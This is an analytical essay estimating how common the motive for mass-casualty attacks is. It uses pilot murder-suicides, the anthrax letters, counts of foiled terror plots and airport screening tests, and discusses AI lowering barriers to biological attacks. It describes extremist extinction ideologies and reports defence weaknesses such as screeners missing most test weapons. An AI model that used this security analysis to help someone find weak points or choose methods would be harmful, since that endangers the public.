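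A mass-casualty attack usually wouldn't serve a terrorist group's aims. A group depends on a wider population for money, shelter and recruits, and could lose all three if its supporters came to see it as a gang of deranged murderers. Marxist groups such as the FARC in Colombia and the Shining Path in Peru expected to govern one day and did not want to inherit a poisoned country. A massive attack would also provoke a massive response, and Forest finds very few cases of groups that knowingly chose an operation whose success would destroy them. Such groups can also achieve most of what they need with conventional weapons.

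Fear of retaliation is deterrence, so it counts as a defence. The other reasons are about motive and would remain even if no government could retaliate. Killing much of a country's population is a bad plan for a group that wants to rule it, even if the country has no defences.

As evidence that strategic constraints matter, Forest points out that the materials for some of these weapons became easier to find over several decades, with no real rise in attacks or plots. If only practical obstacles had held groups back, attacks and plots should have increased. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because Forest also describes governments tightening controls over part of the same period, which could have offset the easier access to materials.

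Forest then sorts groups by how strongly each kind of constraint affects them. Most face strong constraints of both kinds. Al-Qaeda had openly declared an interest in these weapons, so practical obstacles were holding it back more than strategy was. In 2012, Forest knew of no group for which both kinds were weak. The most likely candidate would be an apocalyptic cult, since mass death could be part of its plan. Groups that divide the world sharply into "us" and "them" might also feel freer to use such weapons, particularly if they live far from their enemies, but Forest found too few cases to establish a link.

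Even some cult attacks had immediate aims that were local and practical. Followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned restaurant diners in Oregon in 1984 to influence a local election, and Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway to distract the police from an investigation. Apocalyptic beliefs may have made these attacks easier to justify.

### People who want everyone dead

These constraints would matter little to someone who wanted to end humanity, since there would be no supporters to lose and no country to govern. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) finds that several groups and individuals have shown an interest in human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, but that their ambition vastly exceeded their ability. A record of successful attacks would miss nearly all of them, but their existence counts against the simplest version of the scarce-motive explanation,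 which is that nobody wants such an outcome.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three sets of beliefs that could lead a group to want this. The first is that the world is corrupt and that destroying it will make way for a better one. Aum Shinrikyo held a belief of this kind. Many others who share it are content to wait for God or nature to destroy the world, and Kallenborn and Ackerman regard as dangerous only those who feel obliged to help.

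A second set of beliefs puts the rest of nature above human beings. The Gaia Liberation Front called humanity a virus in its manifesto, and the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions. A group called RISE planned to kill humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of its own members. Others had more limited aims. Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation but not the human species.

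The third comes from moral philosophy. Negative utilitarianism holds that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a strong version of it seems to approve of a "benevolent world-exploder", who ends all suffering by ending all life. His example is best known as an objection to the theory. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had explicitly adopted the view as a cause.

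On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing only himself. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to a belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that not existing is best. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) quotes a recording in which the bomber appears to say, "Basically I'm anti-life." Baumgartner places him among the "promortalists", a fringe who think that all beings capable of suffering should die, preferably soon.

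He wanted to end life on Earth, but destroying one clinic could not do that. The target looks like a symbol, and he had set up a website to explain himself, so he behaved much like the terrorists Jenkins described in 1975. OPB reported that investigators had not said why he chose that clinic, and nobody can know whether he would have used a far deadlier weapon if he could have. Prosecutors charged a second man, who they say shared his views, with supplying materials for the bomb.

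Baumgartner sees the bombing as part of a wider trend that American officials call "nihilistic violent extremism". The FBI had more than 250 cases related to one online network, 764. That number is a poor measure of how many people want to end humanity, because much of what the network does is exploit children and other vulnerable people.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks that people who want to bring down civilisation are less unusual than they seem. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Esvelt distinguished them from people who want to kill everyone, and described several reasons someone might hold either view. A person might value wild nature above humanity, be so depressed that life in general seems not worth living, or believe that people were happier as hunter-gatherers. Esvelt, who was a fairly radical environmentalist as a teenager, says that a great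 many people have expressed the thought that nature would be better off without humans.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that thinking this is very different from acting on it. Esvelt answered mainly with the example of Kaczynski, who gave up a post at Berkeley, moved to a cabin and spent years sending bombs to people he associated with technology. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt points out that destroying the industrial system would kill billions of people. He asks whether a modern Kaczynski would study virology, and answers "Maybe."

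Kaczynski shows that a person can combine great ability with patience and a destructive goal, but he doesn't show that many people do. Esvelt's other main example is Aum Shinrikyo, which had a trained virologist among its senior members. Two famous cases in the past half-century, among millions of scientists and engineers, are what we would expect if the combination exists but is very rare.

### The apocalyptic residual

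The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a name for the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls them the "apocalyptic residual". His case that they exist, and that they could matter, has four steps:

1. People differ so much in character and circumstances that some fraction of them would choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating.
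2. A randomly chosen person therefore has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause mass destruction. The reason might be hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or plain curiosity about what would happen.
3. In a large enough population, even a small chance per person makes it nearly certain that some such people exist.
4. If a technology puts mass destruction within reach of enough people, some of those who want it will be able to cause it.

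Bostrom concludes that such a technology would make catastrophe extremely likely unless governments became far better at stopping people before they act. He leaves open whether one will ever appear.

The first step is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how large the fraction is. If it were one person in a trillion, there would probably be nobody of this kind alive today. The argument therefore depends mostly on the word "appreciable" in the second step. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue similarly that among eight billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. The record supports a handful, but it is much harder to say whether the number is really hundreds or hundreds of thousands.

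The fourth step depends on the overlap between the people who want mass destruction and the people who could cause it. If a share *s* of people belong to the residual, and *N* people have the means, the chance that at least one person is in both groups is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. This assumes that capable people are neither more nor less likely than others to belong to the residual. The shares in this table are invented:

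| People with the means | *s* = 1 in 1,000,000 (8,000 people worldwide) | *s* = 1 in 100,000 (80,000 people) | *s* = 1 in 10,000 (800,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In the top left corner of the table, thousands of people in the world would end civilisation if they could, but the chance that any of them has the means is only 1 in 1,000. Almost nobody would ever meet such a person, and the historical record would look peaceful. Such people could therefore be extremely rare and still certainly exist. The danger depends on how many there are and how many people have the means. Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, expects that within a decade tens of thousands of people will have the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. That is roughly the middle row, where the chance that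 someone has both the motive and the means ranges from 3% to 95%, depending on the share of people who want to end civilisation, which nobody has measured.

How much harm one person can do also matters. Bostrom notes that if each attacker could destroy only one city, devastating civilisation would take hundreds of them. If releasing a disease once could kill billions, one success would be enough, so that method could be much harder to carry out and still be just as dangerous.

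Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that, with present technology, one person would find it much harder than a group to threaten humanity, and that the members of a group would mostly have to share the aim. Private despair or delusion can lead one person to want everyone dead, but an organisation needs a belief system that others can adopt, and very few belief systems have human extinction as a goal. They consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will cause such a catastrophe in the near to medium term. The argument about groups would no longer hold if one person could do the work alone.

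Jeff Kaufman, who works on preventing engineered pandemics, expects that to change. An attack takes knowledge, talent, resources and motivation. As technology reduces how much of the first three an attacker needs, it also reduces how motivated they have to be. A plan that once took ten years of devotion might take only one, and more people would devote one year to an attack than ten. More people would then try, even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

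The evidence from easy attacks suggests this effect has limits. A sympathiser can easily carry out a small attack with a car or a knife, yet on Jenkins's figures only about 1 in 2,400 made any attack at all in 16 years. Making mass killing easier would probably not turn large numbers of people into mass killers. But the 25 attackers in his calculation killed fewer than 100 people between them, and if each had been able to kill thousands, the same small number of people would have caused a series of catastrophes.

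Kaufman would add that people who want extinction see no point in killing a few strangers, so car attacks don't show how many of them there are. The Palm Springs bomber is a counterexample, because he wanted all life to end and still made a small attack. If people with his views often do that, the rarity of such attacks suggests that few people hold those views. But he is only one case, and he wasn't the kind of person who worries Kaufman most, who is careful enough to work in secret for years.

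Kaufman also thinks that the belief that humanity should end is disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people who trust moral arguments wherever they lead, though this is an impression he doesn't support with data. If he is right, capable people are more likely than average to belong to the residual, and every figure in the table is too low. But the opposite is just as easy to imagine, since the years of steady work and cooperation needed to become a scientist may put off or weed out most people who want everyone dead.

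## People who already hold the means

Surveys, manifestos and recruitment figures are indirect evidence about motive. Insiders provide a more direct test, because they face so few obstacles that their rate of attacks is close to *m*, the share who try.

Airline pilots are the best case to study, because there are hundreds of thousands of them and investigators examine almost every airliner crash. Brian Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth, a former aviation security official, note in intersec's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023) that pilots dislike queuing at airport security with passengers. The pilots correctly point out that they wouldn't need to smuggle a weapon aboard to destroy their own aircraft.

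### One pilot in a million

The calculation divides the number of deliberate crashes by the number of pilot-years, where a pilot-year is one pilot working for one year. Ten crashes in ten million pilot-years would be a rate of one per million pilot-years. The rate is the same whether the ten million came from a million pilots over ten years or 250,000 pilots over forty.

For *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, Kenedi and colleagues (2016) searched medical databases, accident reports and aviation safety websites up to April 2015. They found six airliners that their own pilots had crashed on purpose, though three of these cases were only "probable". The first crash was in Japan in 1982, and the last was a Germanwings flight in the French Alps in 2015. The six crashes killed 572 people. Jenkins and Butterworth list the same six, out of more than a billion flights over 40 years.

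Two more crashes may belong on the list. A Bloomberg analysis in Insurance Journal (2022) includes Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board. The official inquiry found that someone had probably flown it off course on purpose, but did not establish who or why. The other is the China Eastern crash of 2022, which killed 132 people. Data that American investigators released in May 2026 support the theory that it was deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel*, but China has still not published a final report. The Air India crash of 2025, which killed 260 people, doesn't belong in the count yet because investigators had not published a cause as of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026).

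The number of airline pilots is uncertain. The training company CAE put it at about 290,000 in 2017, as reported in AIN's *More than 250,000 New Airline Pilots Needed by 2027* (2017). Boeing's *Pilot and Technician Outlook 2025-2044* (2025) gives 315,000 for 2024, excluding business jets. CAE's figure for 2025 is 382,000, according to AOPA's *We want you!*, and using it would lower the rates below by about a fifth. The table uses 300,000 for the years since 2013. For the longer period it uses a guessed average of 200,000, because air travel grew several times over in those years and the workforce must have grown too.

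| Period | Crashes counted | Pilot-years | Crashes per million pilot-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2022 | 2 (the clearest cases) | 3.0 million | 0.7 |
| 2013–2022 | 4 (with Malaysia 370 and China Eastern) | 3.0 million | 1.3 |
| 2013–2025 | 2 | 3.9 million | 0.5 |
| 2013–2025 | 4 | 3.9 million | 1.0 |
| 1982–2025 | 6 | 8.8 million | 0.7 |
| 1982–2025 | 8 | 8.8 million | 0.9 |

The decade from 2013 to 2022 starts and ends with a crash, which makes its rate look too high, and adding three more years corrects some of that. Chance matters more than the choice of years, because a count of four is consistent with a long-run average as low as one or as high as ten. Even if all four crashes were deliberate, the true rate since 2013 could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 per million pilots a year. A fair summary is one pilot in a million each year, or one in 33,000 over a thirty-year career.

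Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that many capable people want to kill and only defences or difficulty stop them. In the invented examples of strong defences and great difficulty, one in 10,000 capable people made an attempt each year. At that rate, 300,000 pilots would make 30 attempts a year, and most would succeed. The actual rate is one crash every three to six years.

Jenkins and Butterworth count 91 attempts since September 2001 by people outside the cockpit to hijack, bomb or shoot their way onto an airliner, which killed 427 people in all. Over roughly the same period, the four suspected pilot crashes killed 554. Pilots hardly ever try, but they usually succeed. Since outsiders try more often and usually fail, something besides a lack of motive must help stop them.

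### What a pilot's suicide can and can't show

Most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die, and their passengers died with them. Kenedi and colleagues found money trouble, broken relationships, conflict at work and mental illness in the pilots' lives, but no pattern that would have identified them in advance. In all six airliner cases they studied, everyone who died was on board, which suggests that the pilots weren't trying to kill as many people as they could. If so, the share of pilots who want mass death for its own sake is well below one in a million a year, and there may be none in the record.

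On the other hand, a pilot who crashes an airliner will almost certainly die, although the captain in the 1982 case survived because his crew fought him for the controls. The count therefore leaves out anyone who is willing to kill hundreds of people but unwilling to die. A scientist or engineer with another means of destruction might expect to survive and even escape arrest, so the rate among them could be higher.

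Attacks are extremely rare even among suicidal pilots. In one survey, 4.1% of airline pilots said that within the past two weeks they had thought about self-harm or about being better off dead, according to *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*. That would be about 12,000 of the world's 300,000 pilots at any one time, and nearly all of them continue to land their planes safely.

Medical screening may explain part of the low rate, but probably not much. Kenedi and colleagues expect working pilots to have a lower suicide rate than the public, because doctors check them for mental illness and addiction. But surveys cited by Insurance Journal suggest that pilots think about suicide about as often as everyone else. A panel that advised the US aviation regulator in 2015 found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent a crash like Germanwings. Pilots also have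 a good reason to hide depression, because they could lose their medical certificate. WTOP News' *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026) reports that getting it back can mean months without pay.

Years of training and steady work may exclude more people than medical checks do, so the rate among pilots is not a reliable estimate of the rate in the general population.

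Some cases are probably missing too. Egypt's government never accepted that a pilot brought down an EgyptAir flight in 1999, and pilots' associations often dispute such findings. Kenedi and colleagues treat the known cases as a minimum, and they left out attempts that ended in a safe landing. But even if there were five attempts for every known crash, the rate would be about five in a million a year, only a twentieth of the one in 10,000 assumed in the rival explanations.

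### Biologists and the anthrax letters

Steph Batalis told Transformer that having the skills for a biological attack doesn't necessarily mean wanting to carry one out. The pilot method gives a rough idea of how strongly the American record supports that claim.

Nearly 10,000 people earn a US doctorate in biology or biomedicine every year. If that number had been constant and each of them worked for 30 years, there would be about 300,000 at work at any time, and they would have worked 7.5 million person-years since 2001. The real figure is lower, because American universities used to award fewer doctorates. One deadly attack in that time, the anthrax letters, is a rate of 0.13 per million person-years. If biologists carried out attacks as often as pilots deliberately crash their planes, there would have been seven or eight attacks.

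Every airline pilot can crash an airliner, but most biologists have never handled anything dangerous and could not easily make a weapon. If only one in ten had the skill and access, the pilot rate would predict 0.75 attacks, close to the single attack counted. The biologist count also includes only an attack that killed someone. A biologist who tried in secret and gave up would leave no trace, whereas a pilot's attempt is hard to miss. The lower rate among biologists therefore doesn't show that they are less willing to kill than pilots.

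The one attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, is uncertain evidence about insiders. The letters were sent to news organisations and two US senators that autumn, and they killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the attack and later won a settlement worth millions of dollars. It then investigated Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

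No court tested that conclusion. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011 and found it consistent with the anthrax having come from a stock that Ivins kept, but said the science alone was not conclusive. Other people had access to that stock, and some of his colleagues doubted he could have done the work without anyone noticing. A panel of psychiatrists who studied his medical records agreed with the FBI, and thought his history should have kept him out of such a laboratory.

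Whether the culprit was Ivins or another scientist with similar access hardly affects the count of deadly attacks by lone American biologists. But that count would be zero if the letters came from a government or an organised group.

If the FBI was right, even this attack is weak evidence of a wish for mass death. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins feared for his vaccine programme and believed a public scare would save it. The first letters included advice to take penicillin, which someone seeking as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to give. His motive would then have been closer to the one Jenkins described, wanting a lot of people watching.

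### When nearly everyone holds the means

There are more than a billion motor vehicles in the world, and Jenkins writes that an attack with one requires only a cold-blooded attacker. Yet few drivers carried out such attacks in the thirty years after a young woman killed eight people with a lorry in Prague in 1973. In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen recommended vehicle attacks in an online magazine, and in 2014 a spokesman for Islamic State (ISIS) called for them in a speech. In the sixteen months after the Nice attack of July 2016, drivers attacked people in Berlin, London, Stockholm, Barcelona and New York. The idea also spread to people who had no sympathy for jihadists. A white nationalist used a car against protesters in Charlottesville in 2017, and a man who hated women drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto in 2018.

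Most cities put up barriers only after the attacks had started, so *N*, *d* and *w* hardly changed, and the increase must have come almost entirely from *m*. But *m* remained tiny. Even if a billion drivers carried out 50 vehicle attacks a year, that would be one driver in 20 million, about a twentieth of the rate for pilots.

It isn't clear that the propaganda made more people want to kill. Some of the drivers would probably have used a knife, a gun or a bomb if nobody had suggested a vehicle, in which case it changed the method more than the number of attackers. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of AI, Dario Amodei similarly describes the style of mass murder as a kind of fad. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied famous predecessors, then mass shootings took over. Amodei knows of no technological change that could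 explain the switch.

On either account, the fact that nobody has used a particular weapon for decades is poor evidence that nobody will. The number of people who want to kill strangers may stay fairly steady while their choice of weapon changes within a few years, so a weapon that has never been common could become common.

Pilots may imitate each other too, though the evidence is thin. In the year after September 2001, suicides made up 3.68 times as large a share of fatal accidents among American private pilots as before, according to *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period*. The effect had mostly disappeared by the third year. But the first year had only four suicides, so one or two fewer would have changed the result a lot. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* looked for the same effect after the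 2015 crash and found 3 suicides among 454 fatal US accidents, compared with 6 among 1,292 in the five years before. That increase, from 0.46% to 0.66%, could easily be chance.

Deliberate crashes are rare, but they have not stopped. In July 2026 the authorities in Beijing announced that a pilot had deliberately flown a small plane into the headquarters of a state-owned financial company (Pak, 2026, *Beijing authorities determine a pilot deliberately crashed a small plane*). This crash falls outside the airline count.

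Publicity seems able to multiply *m* several times over, at least for one method and for a while, and Kurzman's figures for Gaza suggest that war can increase it far more. The rate of one in a million applies to airline pilots in the decades for which there are counts, and a different political movement or a well-publicised example could raise it.

### Are capable people less likely to want it?

Amodei argues that the people most able to kill on a huge scale may be less likely than others to want to. He says someone who could release a plague is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career, a stable and disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person is unlikely to give that up to kill strangers for no benefit, unless driven by pure malice, an intense grievance or instability. Amodei accepts that there are exceptions, and names Kaczynski and Ivins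 (who he says "seems to have" been behind the anthrax letters). He says such people become famous because they are so unusual, and that their ability makes them hard to catch, as with Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

One argument is that the traits that get a person through a doctorate are rarely found in someone who wants mass death. Another is that people with that training have careers to lose. This second argument is weaker, because people do lose their careers, and a scientist who has just been ruined still has the skill but little career left to protect. Several of the airline pilots had trouble at work, and the FBI believed that Ivins was afraid of losing his life's work.

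The pilot rate can't show whether the correlation exists, because that would require comparing skilled and unskilled people who have the same means, and airlines don't let unskilled people fly planes. Terrorist groups offer a better comparison because people of all kinds join them, and the best-known finding about these groups is evidence against Amodei's view.

Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, two social scientists, collected the biographies of several hundred Islamist militants for a 2009 article and their 2016 book, *Engineers of Jihad*. They found that the militants were much better educated than their countrymen, and that engineers were overrepresented among the graduates. In the article's sample from the Muslim world, about 44% of the militants whose degree subject was known had studied engineering. The figure would have been closer to 12% if engineers had been only as common among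 them as among male graduates in their countries.

Those two percentages imply that an engineer was about six times as likely as another graduate to become a militant. (The odds are 44 to 56 among the militants and 12 to 88 among graduates in general, a ratio of about 5.8.) Militant engineers are still uncommon. If other graduates joined at Kurzman's rate of about 1 in 15,000, about 1 in 2,600 engineers would join.

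Amodei anticipates an objection of this kind, though he doesn't name Gambetta and Hertog. He replies that if an attack is hard to carry out, those who succeed must be capable, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated in the population. This is a good answer to the observation that successful terrorists are often well educated. It is a weaker answer to the finding that engineers are overrepresented among militants, because Gambetta and Hertog counted members of militant groups whether or not they had carried out a difficult attack. The reply would still hold if groups had recruited engineers for their technical skills, but Gambetta and Hertog considered that explanation and did not find it convincing.

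Gambetta and Hertog preferred a combination of two other explanations. Many engineers in the Middle East and North Africa had worked hard for a prestigious degree and then found no suitable jobs in their stagnant economies. They also think that engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, and that radical Islamism appeals to the same taste. Engineers were almost absent from violent left-wing groups, where the typical graduate had studied the humanities or social sciences.

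The engineers are therefore evidence against a general rule that skilled people are less drawn to violence, but they support one of Amodei's reasons for it, which is that people with good careers have a lot to lose. These engineers did not have the careers they had expected. The correlation seems to depend on the cause people would be fighting for and on how well a society treats its graduates. Nearly all of these militants also joined movements with political aims, such as overthrowing the Egyptian government, so they are poor evidence about whether virologists want to cause a plague.

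Amodei worries that AI will break the link between ability and motive by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist. His worry could be justified even if he is wrong about that link, because the number of capable people can matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people can carry out some attack today and that each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying it in a given year. That makes about one attempt a century. A new technology then gives the same ability to another 100 million people. If they are no more inclined to attack than the experts were, there will be about ten attempts a year. If they are ten times as inclined, there will be about a hundred. The greater inclination raises the rate of attempts tenfold, while the increase in capable people raises it a thousandfold.

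Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than novices. An aggrieved virologist with AI help starts much closer to success than an untrained person. This concern is compatible with Amodei's view, since he also expects AI to let experts do more damage, but it places the danger in a smaller group of people. The pilot and biologist figures are a better guide to that group's motives.

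Amodei takes most seriously the objection that violent people might not want the new ability. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and has little in common with the military fantasies of many mass killers. They might also get bored or fail during months of careful work, even with an AI guiding every step. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on", because motives can change for any reason or none. Vehicle attacks give some support to both parts of that judgement. For decades almost nobody used vehicles as weapons, though they were widely available, and then people in half a dozen countries did so within about two years.

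## How much defences stop

Outsiders who attack airliners fail much more often than pilots who do, and defences are the obvious reason. But airliners are unusually well guarded, so they don't show how well defences work elsewhere.

People can act against an attack in four ways. Governments and companies can control dangerous materials by guarding them or checking who orders them. Police and intelligence services can look for the plotters. Checkpoints, barriers and locked doors can protect the target. After an attack, rescuers and doctors can reduce the number of deaths. In the formula for successful attacks, the first three mostly lower *d* (getting past the defences), and medical care lowers *w* (killing enough people).

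Medical care can determine whether an attack becomes a massacre, though arguments about terrorism tend to leave it out. The two bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American health officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics as a precaution, but nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have died.

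### How known plots ended

Most of the evidence about policing comes from lists of plots. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) lists 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009 that aimed to cause casualties or catastrophic damage. The plotters carried out 18 of them, including attacks in which bombs failed to go off. The other 68 (79%) never reached the point of an attack. *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11*, by Carafano and Zuckerman of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, covers only Islamist plots and counts a similar share as thwarted, 53 of 60.

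Most of the 68 foiled plots were uncovered through ordinary detective work. Federal law enforcement supplied the first clue in 20 of them, members of the public in another 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence agencies in 13. In 12 cases a plotter unknowingly asked an informant or undercover agent for help. In another 12, police found the plot while investigating another crime, such as a robbery. Only three full investigations began because someone connected scattered pieces of information, although the public record may omit secret work of that kind.

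*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots from 1987 to October 2010, including plots against Americans abroad. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. The plotters called off nine and tried but failed to carry out 15. Dahl could not establish what happened in the remaining 24. Of the 89 plots that the authorities stopped inside the United States, 66 involved an informant, an undercover agent or a tip from the public. Only 11 involved intercepted messages. In five cases the plotters gave themselves away by making public threats.

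The Fort Dix case is typical of the later plots. In January 2006 a group of men in New Jersey took a videotape to an electronics shop to have it copied. A shop assistant saw men on the tape chanting and firing what looked like automatic rifles, and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months and arrested the men when two of them tried to buy machine guns. A court later convicted five of them of conspiring to kill soldiers.

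Among the 152 plots whose ending Dahl could establish, outsiders stopped 84% and only 10% failed in the attempt. If difficulty were the main obstacle, we would expect many more to fail in the attempt. This suggests that defences were the bigger obstacle, at least for these plots, which mostly involved guns and bombs, though some of the people arrested would have failed anyway.

### Plotters who would have got nowhere

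The best-known critics of these counts are John Mueller, an American political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an Australian engineer. In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012) they examined 50 cases of Islamist plots against the United States since September 2001. They found that most of the plotters were incompetent, with grand ambitions and little idea how to achieve them. In many cases an informant or undercover officer had joined the plot, and some of these infiltrators did much of the planning or supplied a fake weapon. Mueller and Stewart doubt that many of the plotters would have done serious damage if the police had left them alone.

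Dahl reports several findings that support them. Researchers at Syracuse University found that in the five years after September 2001, only about one in five federal cases against people identified as international terrorists ended in a conviction. Brian Jenkins has observed that terrorists spend much of their spare time talking about operations, partly as fantasy, so interrogators hear about plots that nobody was going to carry out. After the FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, President Bush announced that the authorities had broken an al-Qaeda cell in nearby Buffalo. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men were planning an attack.

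Sting operations are hard to interpret as evidence of how much defences stop. A man who agrees to set off what he believes is a bomb has shown that he is willing to kill, so he counts towards *m*. But he may have had no chance of getting a real bomb, in which case the police prevented nothing. He might also never have agreed without months of encouragement from an informant. Some of these men would eventually have found a real accomplice, but nobody knows how many.

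We can put limits on how much this matters. The table uses Strom and colleagues' 18 executed and 68 foiled plots to estimate how many attacks there would have been without the arrests.

| Assumption | Attacks without arrests | Compared with the actual 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the foiled plots would have gone ahead | 35 | 1.9 times as many |
| Half would have gone ahead | 52 | 2.9 times |
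| All would have gone ahead | 86 | 4.8 times |
| All would have gone ahead, and the authorities secretly stopped another 68 | 154 | 8.6 times |

On these figures, policing cut the number of attacks by a factor of between two and nine. This is a large benefit, but far too small to explain why attacks are so rare. In the invented example of strong defences, only one attempt in 200 got through. If that were true of the United States, the 18 executed plots would imply 3,600 plots in eleven years, and the authorities would have had to stop about 3,500 of them in secret. Some arrests could plausibly have stayed secret, but arrests on that scale would have led to trials, prisoners and leaks.

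The plots themselves were also few. Eighty-six in eleven years is about eight a year, in a country of some 300 million people. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States*, a Stanford University project, covers 121 jihadist plots there from 1993 to 2017, or about five a year. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, Dahl (2021) counted 230 thwarted attacks in the United States and found that plots with domestic causes had clearly outnumbered those of foreign groups since 2001. None of these lists is complete, but they would have to miss nearly all plots for would-be mass killers to be common.

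The 79% figure from Strom and colleagues also excludes more than 135 small attacks on property, including arson and vandalism, by animal rights and environmental groups. The authorities foiled none of these in advance, and including them would lower the share foiled to 31% at most. One reason for the difference is that police give attacks on property a lower priority, so the contrast is some evidence that police attention works. Another is that arsons prevented in advance don't get reported in the news. The attacks also show that people willing to break the law for a cause could act repeatedly without being caught beforehand, and that most of them chose to attack only property.

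### Large plots and small ones

All of this concerns plots of every size, and the largest may be easier to stop because each extra member might give the plot away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member has a one-in-five chance of doing so. A lone plotter then stays hidden 80% of the time, a group of five 33%, and a group of 19, the number of hijackers in 2001, a little over 1%.

Strom and colleagues' data show a weaker version of this pattern. Lone individuals carried out nearly 30% of their plots, and groups carried out 16% of theirs. But large organisations did slightly better than small groups, presumably because they had more money and training, and teaching members discipline partly offsets the disadvantage of having more of them.

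A plot that leaks can still succeed if nobody acts on the leak. The CIA knew that two of the 19 September 11 hijackers had attended a meeting of terrorists in Malaysia and then travelled to the United States, but it did not tell the FBI in time. Strom and colleagues found missed clues of this kind in seven of the 18 executed plots. In four, agencies never properly followed up the clue, and in the other three the attackers were already under investigation or court supervision. Better police work might have stopped some of these attacks.

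The share of plots foiled also depends on what plotters choose to attempt. In a 2014 analysis, RANE, a risk-intelligence company, puzzled over how many untrained jihadists had failed at spectacular bombings or been caught in stings when they could have carried out simple attacks, as al-Qaeda's propagandists had been urging. Plotters who insist on plans beyond their ability make the police look more effective. More patient and realistic plotters would probably have succeeded more often.

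### Hijackings before and after screening

Airport screening is the classic example of successfully protecting a target. The journalist Brendan Koerner counts more than 130 hijackings in the United States from 1968 to 1972, when passengers could usually board without a search. In January 1973 the government made airlines screen every passenger. There were 11 hijackings over the next four years.

In 1978 the economist William Landes estimated how much of the fall was due to the new measures. He related the number of hijackings in earlier years to the risks hijackers faced, then used that relationship to forecast how many there would have been from 1973 to 1976 without screening and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level. He estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more, for a total of 52 to 78 instead of 11. On his estimate, the measures reduced hijackings by a factor of roughly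 five to seven.

The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973, around the time screening began, to prosecute or return hijackers, which removed the favourite destination. Most hijackers of the period wanted a free trip to Cuba, a ransom or attention, and few wanted to kill the passengers. In a 2005 study of 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003, Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero found that tighter security reduced non-terrorist hijackings, but they found no significant effect on terrorist ones.

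The most impressive figure for screening therefore comes from people who weren't trying to commit mass murder. The September 2001 hijackers all passed through checkpoints. Since then, airlines have fitted stronger cockpit doors, and passengers who once expected hijackers to fly them to Havana now fight back. But the stronger doors can also help an attacker. In 2015 the Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane.

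### Checks that failed their tests

In June 2015 ABC News reported the leaked results of tests in which undercover investigators tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints. Screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, John Roth, the inspector general responsible for the tests, told Congress that 115 audits over eleven years had found no improvement in some systems despite billions of dollars in spending. The audits repeatedly found that staff had not followed procedure.

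The government retrained its screeners, and queues got longer. More tests in 2017 still found failings, and a source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80%. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later watched 26 tests. HSToday reports that it found the government had become better at running tests, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses had not fully worked.

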